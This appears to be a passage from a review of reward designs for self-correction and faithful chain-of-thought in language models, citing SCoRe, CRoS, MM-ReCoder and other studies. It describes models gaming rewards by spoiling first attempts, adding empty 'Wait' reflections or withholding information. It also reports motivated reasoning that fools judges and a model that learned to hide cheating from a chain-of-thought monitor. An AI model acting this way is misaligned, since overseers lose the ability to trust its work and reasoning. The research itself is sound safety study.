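A similar reward did produce evasive reasoning. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle. The model earned a bonus when its final answer was right but it had not given that answer when forced to respond at earlier points in its reasoning. Its responses to new puzzles averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 after ordinary training, and only 27% of its chains of thought explicitly derived the answer. Its accuracy on new kinds of puzzle was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training. The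 team thinks the model learned to leave out useful information, which made its answers closer to guesses and so more likely to change wherever the reasoning was cut short.

Progressive confidence shaping gives a model less incentive to withhold its answer until the end. The bonus in *CRoS* was highest when forced answers were wrong at every point before the end. Under Gai and colleagues' weights, a model that reveals the answer only at the final checkpoint gains 0.5η, but one that has it from 60% onwards gains 0.9η. The damage in *CRoS* also depended on the training data, and nearly disappeared with training on five kinds of game (40.0% accuracy against 40.8%). To avoid the problem, the *CRoS* team shuffled the reasoning steps instead of cutting them off, and rewarded right answers that became less likely as a result. This raised accuracy on new puzzles to 46.8%, but also made the model more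 likely to go along with misleading hints.

If shaping made reasoning more honest, models should also mention more of what influences them. Gai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B maths problems with misleading hints, such as a wrong answer attributed to a professor. With shaping, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. Most responses still didn't mention the hint, but some of those may have ignored it, because the test counted mentions whether or not the hint changed the answer.

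### Earlier and later versions of the idea

No other team appears to have repeated these experiments, but results from similar rewards suggest what to expect. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each step that made the right answer more probable. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose by 2.5 to 3.0 points over a variant of GRPO. When steps with below-average gains were also penalised, the model learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy. The 42-point gain on hard Countdown therefore looks like an exception.

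Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, wanted a model to do well wherever its reasoning is cut off. They tried to minimise regret, the total shortfall between the best achievable accuracy and the accuracy of forced answers along the way. If the best achievable accuracy is 100%, the response that is nearly sure from the start has a regret of 0.4 over the six checkpoints, and the one that works the answer out has a regret of 3.3, so minimising regret favours the response that progressive confidence shaping rewards less. Qu and colleagues could not compute regret in practice and rewarded progress instead, which improved average accuracy by about one point over GRPO. But their goal shows that being right early is an advantage whenever someone may interrupt the model or stop it to save tokens.

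Ideally, a reward would penalise an early answer only when the evidence doesn't support it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) does this for agents that gather evidence inside a simulator, where software can calculate exactly which answers remain possible. In one example, answering before the evidence is sufficient scores −7.42, while an unnecessary extra step reduces the reward only slightly, through a time discount. Once the evidence leaves only one possible answer, the agent gains by giving it. This calculation isn't available for most questions that people ask a chatbot, so a developer would have to estimate when the evidence was sufficient.

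## Training that rewards a corrected answer, and how it can be gamed

Progressive confidence shaping rewards a model for reaching the right answer gradually. A more direct approach is to let the model answer, have it reconsider and answer again, and base the reward on both answers. Checking them against the known solution shows whether the model fixed a wrong answer, kept a right one, changed a right one to a wrong one, or stayed wrong.

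The first and final answers don't show whether the model checked anything. Suppose it has written that 17 × 24 is 408. It could check this by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25 = 425, which would probably reveal a mistake in the first calculation. Or it could just write "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 408 is correct." In both cases the answer is 408 before and after, so a reward based only on the answers would be the same for a real check and a fake one.

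### Two attempts and a bonus

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, an early and influential method, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before training Gemini 1.5 Flash with it, they had the model solve maths problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and asked for a rewrite, whether or not the solution was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model spoiled far more answers than it fixed.

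Training the model to imitate successful corrections hardly helped. At best, the second attempt was 1.8 points more accurate than the first. The model got better at fixing the errors in its training examples but worse at fixing its own new ones, and it often learned to leave its answer unchanged. This may be why Kang and colleagues also failed to teach correction by imitation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer ran into a different problem. A model can earn the full reward either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the first attempt right and copying it, and in practice it learned to copy. SCoRe's first stage blocks this by maximising

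E[r₂ − βD₁],

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and D₁ measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model. Since the first attempts can barely change, the model can earn more only by revising them better.

The second stage trains both attempts. The first earns r₁, which is 1 if it is right, and the second earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

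with α set to 10. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns the second attempt 11, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one earns −10. By the time the model writes its second attempt, r₁ is already fixed, so this reward is just 11r₂ minus a constant. On average, the bonus has the same effect as giving the second attempt eleven times the weight of the first.

| Model and test | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
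|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The same, with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| The same, with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On maths, the change in accuracy between attempts rose from −11.2 points to +4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. But the model also had fewer errors to fix, and the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Correction improved much more on programming, where the model fixed nearly twice as many problems.

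A model that the team trained to answer only once got 61.8% on the maths problems, so SCoRe's second attempt beat good single-answer training by 2.6 points. Removing the bonus lowered SCoRe's score by 1.8 points, and removing the first stage lowered it by 3.0. These differences are small for a test of 500 problems. The method may also suit some models better, since *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models struggle with the penalty SCoRe uses to stop them from copying.

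### Rewarding the judgement as well as the answer

SCoRe tells the model only that there might be an error. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research have the model argue with itself. It gives an answer, writes the best case it can against that answer in a separate prompt, then rules on whether the objection's answer is right and gives a final answer. The training never rewards the objection, so the model gains nothing by learning to write feeble ones. Leaving out formatting, the reward is

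r₁ + βr₂ + 0.4v − 0.5(caved) − 0.5(stubborn).

v is 1 if the ruling was correct. "Caved" is 1 if the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one, and "stubborn" is 1 if it stayed wrong even though the objection had the right answer. β is normally 1, but it is 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer itself.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested two models on 327 questions, each with objections from 17 sources.

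| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong objection | Ended up right when only the objection was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The original models gave in to most objections, valid or not. Training made them far better at defending right answers but considerably worse at accepting valid corrections. The average of Qwen's success rates on these two tasks rose only from 68.7% to 71.1%, so most of the change could be a general reluctance to switch. To test this, Abbasloo and Cheng gave both versions of Qwen the same objections from two outside models and forced the original to switch as rarely as the trained one. The original's final accuracy was still 12.4 points lower with one outside model's objections and 8.3 points lower with the other's, so the trained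 model had also become better at choosing when to switch.

The trained Qwen gained almost no accuracy from objecting to its own answers. Across nine public tests, it was right 55.6% of the time at first and 55.9% after its own objection. Objections from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helped much more. The original Qwen's first answers were right about 53% of the time. Starting from those answers and Gemini's objections, the trained model reached 66.4%, while the original scored 52.3%. So the training seems most useful when the objection comes from another model.

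SCoRe did not protect models against specific wrong arguments. When Abbasloo and Cheng used it to train Qwen3-8B, the model abandoned a right answer under challenge on 12.2% of questions, compared with 10.3% for the original model and 1.0% with their own method.

Mathematical proofs need a different reward, because they have no short answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a proof and then assess it. Leaving out formatting again, the reward is

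0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the score that a separate verifier model gives the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its assessment. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Honesty therefore pays, but never enough to make a bad proof worth writing.

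The verifier could also game its training, which rewarded it for predicting human experts' scores. It could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues added another model to check that the reported flaws existed, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. But it ran up to 16 rounds of revision on a pool of candidate proofs, with 64 checks of each, so we can't tell from the score how much the honesty reward contributed.

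Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, score each type of revision separately. Correcting a wrong answer gets the highest score, followed by trying and failing to correct one, needlessly revising a right answer, and making a right answer wrong. Average accuracy on eight tests was 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried, depending on the model. The method also shortened responses by up to half.

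### Spoiling the first attempt

A model that earns a bonus for improving can collect it by starting badly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, saw this happen when they trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from a picture. After its first attempt, the model saw the chart its code had drawn, or an error message, and tried again. The reward was

R₂ + γR₁ + η if R₂ > R₁,

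where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two attempts, γ is the credit for the first and η is the bonus for improving.

| First-attempt credit (γ) | Bonus (η) | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to write very poor first attempts, and the share of them that ran at all fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. Someone looking only at the improvement would think the model had become excellent at correcting itself. The final charts were no worse than before, but a user who stopped the model after one attempt would have got a much worse chart. Giving credit for the first attempt removed the incentive to spoil it, and the model went back to copying.

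The payoffs are easier to compare when answers are either right or wrong. The table assumes that a model always writes "Wait" before correcting itself.

| Reward | Right, kept | Right, kept after an empty "Wait" | Wrong, then right | Wrong throughout, with "Wait" | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Copying |
| Final answer, plus 0.1 for improving | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | Spoiling the first answer |
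| The same, plus half credit for the first answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | Copying |
| SCoRe's rewards added together | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 | Spoiling the first answer |
| Final answer, plus 0.1 for "Wait" | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Empty reflection |
| The same, but only if the final answer is right | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | Empty reflection on right answers |

SCoRe would be easy to exploit if it credited the first attempt with the total reward. It instead trains the first attempt on r₁ alone, so a deliberate mistake there only loses a point. Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second's reward, with α reduced to 1. A first attempt then earns 1.8 if both answers are right and 1.6 if only the second is. The model stopped correcting itself, as one would expect from these rewards.

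Tang and colleagues got the best results by separating the attempts in a similar way. They generated one first attempt, had the model revise it several times, and rewarded only the revisions. They then trained both attempts together, with no bonus, and reached a final score of 86.0. The model improved 12.1% of its charts and made 8.2% worse.

Abbasloo and Cheng's reward leaves less room for gaming. A model earns 2.4 if it answers correctly, rejects a wrong objection and keeps its answer. It also earns 2.4 if it starts with a wrong answer, rejects a wrong objection and then gives the right answer, so a deliberate mistake doesn't lower its reward in that case. If the objection is right, the mistake lowers the reward by one point. Abbasloo and Cheng say this exploit has occurred in their codebase, but first answers became more accurate in the runs they report.

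### Writing "Wait" without checking

Rewards for reflection are even easier to game if they depend on wording. *REA-RL* (2025) rewards words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check", to stop a separate reward for brevity from eliminating rechecking. It penalises only the 20% of responses that use these words least, which limits the incentive to keep adding them. But a model can avoid the penalty by writing the words without checking anything.

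Reflective phrases such as "Wait" seem to do little. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), earlier studies found these phrases in models before any reinforcement learning, and the phrases did not raise accuracy by themselves. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) stopped reasoning models from writing "Wait" and "Hmm", which shortened their reasoning without making them less useful overall.

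One common safeguard is to reward reflection only when the final answer is good. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after describing a run in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model earned points for some behaviour whether or not its answer was right. *R2-Write* (2026) does the same for essays and other open-ended writing. As the payoff table shows, this removes the reward for adding reflection for show to a wrong answer, but the model can still earn it by doing so with a right one.

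*OPERA* (2026) gives a step credit only if it contains a reflective word and makes the reference answer more likely, and each additional step earns less. A model could still earn credit by putting "Wait" in front of useful steps it would have written anyway.

Another option is to have a stronger model judge the reflection. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a model such as GPT-4o to score responses from 0 to 10 on how truthful, specific and substantial their checks were. This, together with an earlier stage of fine-tuning, raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests from 58.5% to 65.1%.

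The evidence that reflection itself improved is weaker. The measure is the share of all reflective words that appear in responses with right answers, which rose from 38% to 54%. A model that wrote "Wait" twenty times on every easy question and never on a hard one would score close to 100%. The Martingale Score would have a similar weakness as a reward, since a model that never changed its stated belief would score zero, the best possible result.

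### Reasoning written backwards

Some training data teaches models to justify answers. Developers have many questions with known answers but few with worked reasoning, so they often show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning. A second model then learns from these examples, but has to reason without seeing the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the visible answer shapes such reasoning. Counting words from the answer is the simplest way, but a model can avoid the words and still steer towards the answer. They therefore also calculated

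average over tokens of [H(without the answer) − H(with the answer)],

where H is the model's uncertainty about its next token. If seeing the answer makes each next word much easier to predict, the answer is guiding the text even where it isn't mentioned.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of answer words but strengthened this hidden dependence. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to trying not to think of something, since a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish the mechanism.

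Their alternative is to first write an outline of steps such as "plan", "infer" and "check", with no specific values, and then write the reasoning from it. This reduced dependence on the answer by all of their measures. Models trained on this reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer. The answer is still visible at both stages, so the method lessens the problem but doesn't remove it.

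Developers can also hide the right answer from the model and use it only to filter the results. In their first stage, Wang and colleagues had the model criticise its own solutions this way and kept only the critiques that proved correct. Filtering will still let through some lucky guesses, but the model doesn't have to argue for a conclusion it was given.

### Reasoning left over from training

Reinforcement learning can also preserve reasoning that is no longer useful. Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24 only by writing out 340 and 68. Training rewards responses that contain this working because they tend to be right. Later, the model learns to find 408 in a single forward pass. The working no longer affects the answer, but the reward still applies to the whole response, so training doesn't discourage the working unless the developer penalizes length.

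A reader can't tell leftover working from working that the model needs, so researchers have to change the text and check whether the answer changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for steps where the model's internal preference for the right answer had stopped changing while the text continued. Replacing the text of those steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This shows that much of the later text did not affect the answer, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote it. Possible explanations include leftover habits and imitation of long worked solutions.

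### When instructions conflict with training

Training can give a model a preference that it later justifies. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a simple habit, such as choosing safe options over risky ones. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the principles and reinterpreted them to support the habit.

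In one example, the model had to choose between a path that might lead to hidden treasures and one that was certain to lead to some useful tools. It had learned to play safe, but its instructions were to pursue the highest potential reward. It chose the certain option, and its reasoning justified this by describing the highest potential reward as "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". Another model, which had learned to take risks but had instructions to play safe, distorted its instructions to justify the risky option.

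In these experiments, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles. Howe and Carroll found more motivated reasoning (reasoning that aims at a conclusion the model already favours) with this prompt than when the model only worked through the principles. Motivated reasoning still increased during training without the early question. The experiments used one small model and fewer than 240 training examples per habit, and larger models may behave differently.

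The justifications sometimes fooled the model judging them. With an earlier version of the prompt, the judge missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, though the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro caught it. In a few cases, a judge accepted an answer that broke the principles when it was given the reasoning too, but rejected the same answer when given only the answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

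If the problem is that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, a developer could reward reasoning only when the answer depends on it. One way to test this is to change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. If someone changes 340 to 350 in the multiplication and the model then answers 418 instead of 408, it was using the written working.

A careful model would notice that 17 × 20 isn't 350, correct the error and answer 408, but a reward for matching changes would count this correction as a failure. In the *CRoS* experiments, rewarding the model for depending on the written steps made it more likely to follow misleading hints.

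A better version would change something that ought to change the answer, for example by replacing 24 with 25 in both the question and the working. The model should then answer 425. The reward would also need examples where an altered step contradicts the question, which the model should still not follow. There is some evidence that such training can work. Li and colleagues cite counterfactual simulation training, which made written reasoning more faithful in controlled settings.

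### The risk to monitoring

People who monitor models have a reason to object to all such training. They read the chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, and a model may learn to make its reasoning look good if rewards depend on how it looks. Howe and Carroll cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model at OpenAI for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

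The objection is strongest against rewards that score the text, as Wang and colleagues' does, because the model can learn what the judge scores highly. SCoRe scores only the answers, so it doesn't directly reward the model for sounding thoughtful or hiding anything. Abbasloo and Cheng's reward also includes a ruling, but a program checks it against the known answer. Progressive confidence shaping falls in between, because it scores forced answers, which the model can influence by withholding information.

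Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be informative. Howe and Carroll did not penalise their model for revealing its motives, and it still learned to write misleading justifications. A developer therefore has to compare the reasoning after training with what it would have been without that training, rather than with a perfectly honest record.

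As a precaution, developers can use the monitor's judgements only for testing and keep them out of the reward. They can then check whether models trained to correct themselves become harder to monitor, and choose a different reward if they do. Adding the monitor's score to the reward would make this test unreliable, because a high score could mean either that the reasoning was honest or that the model had learned to game the monitor.
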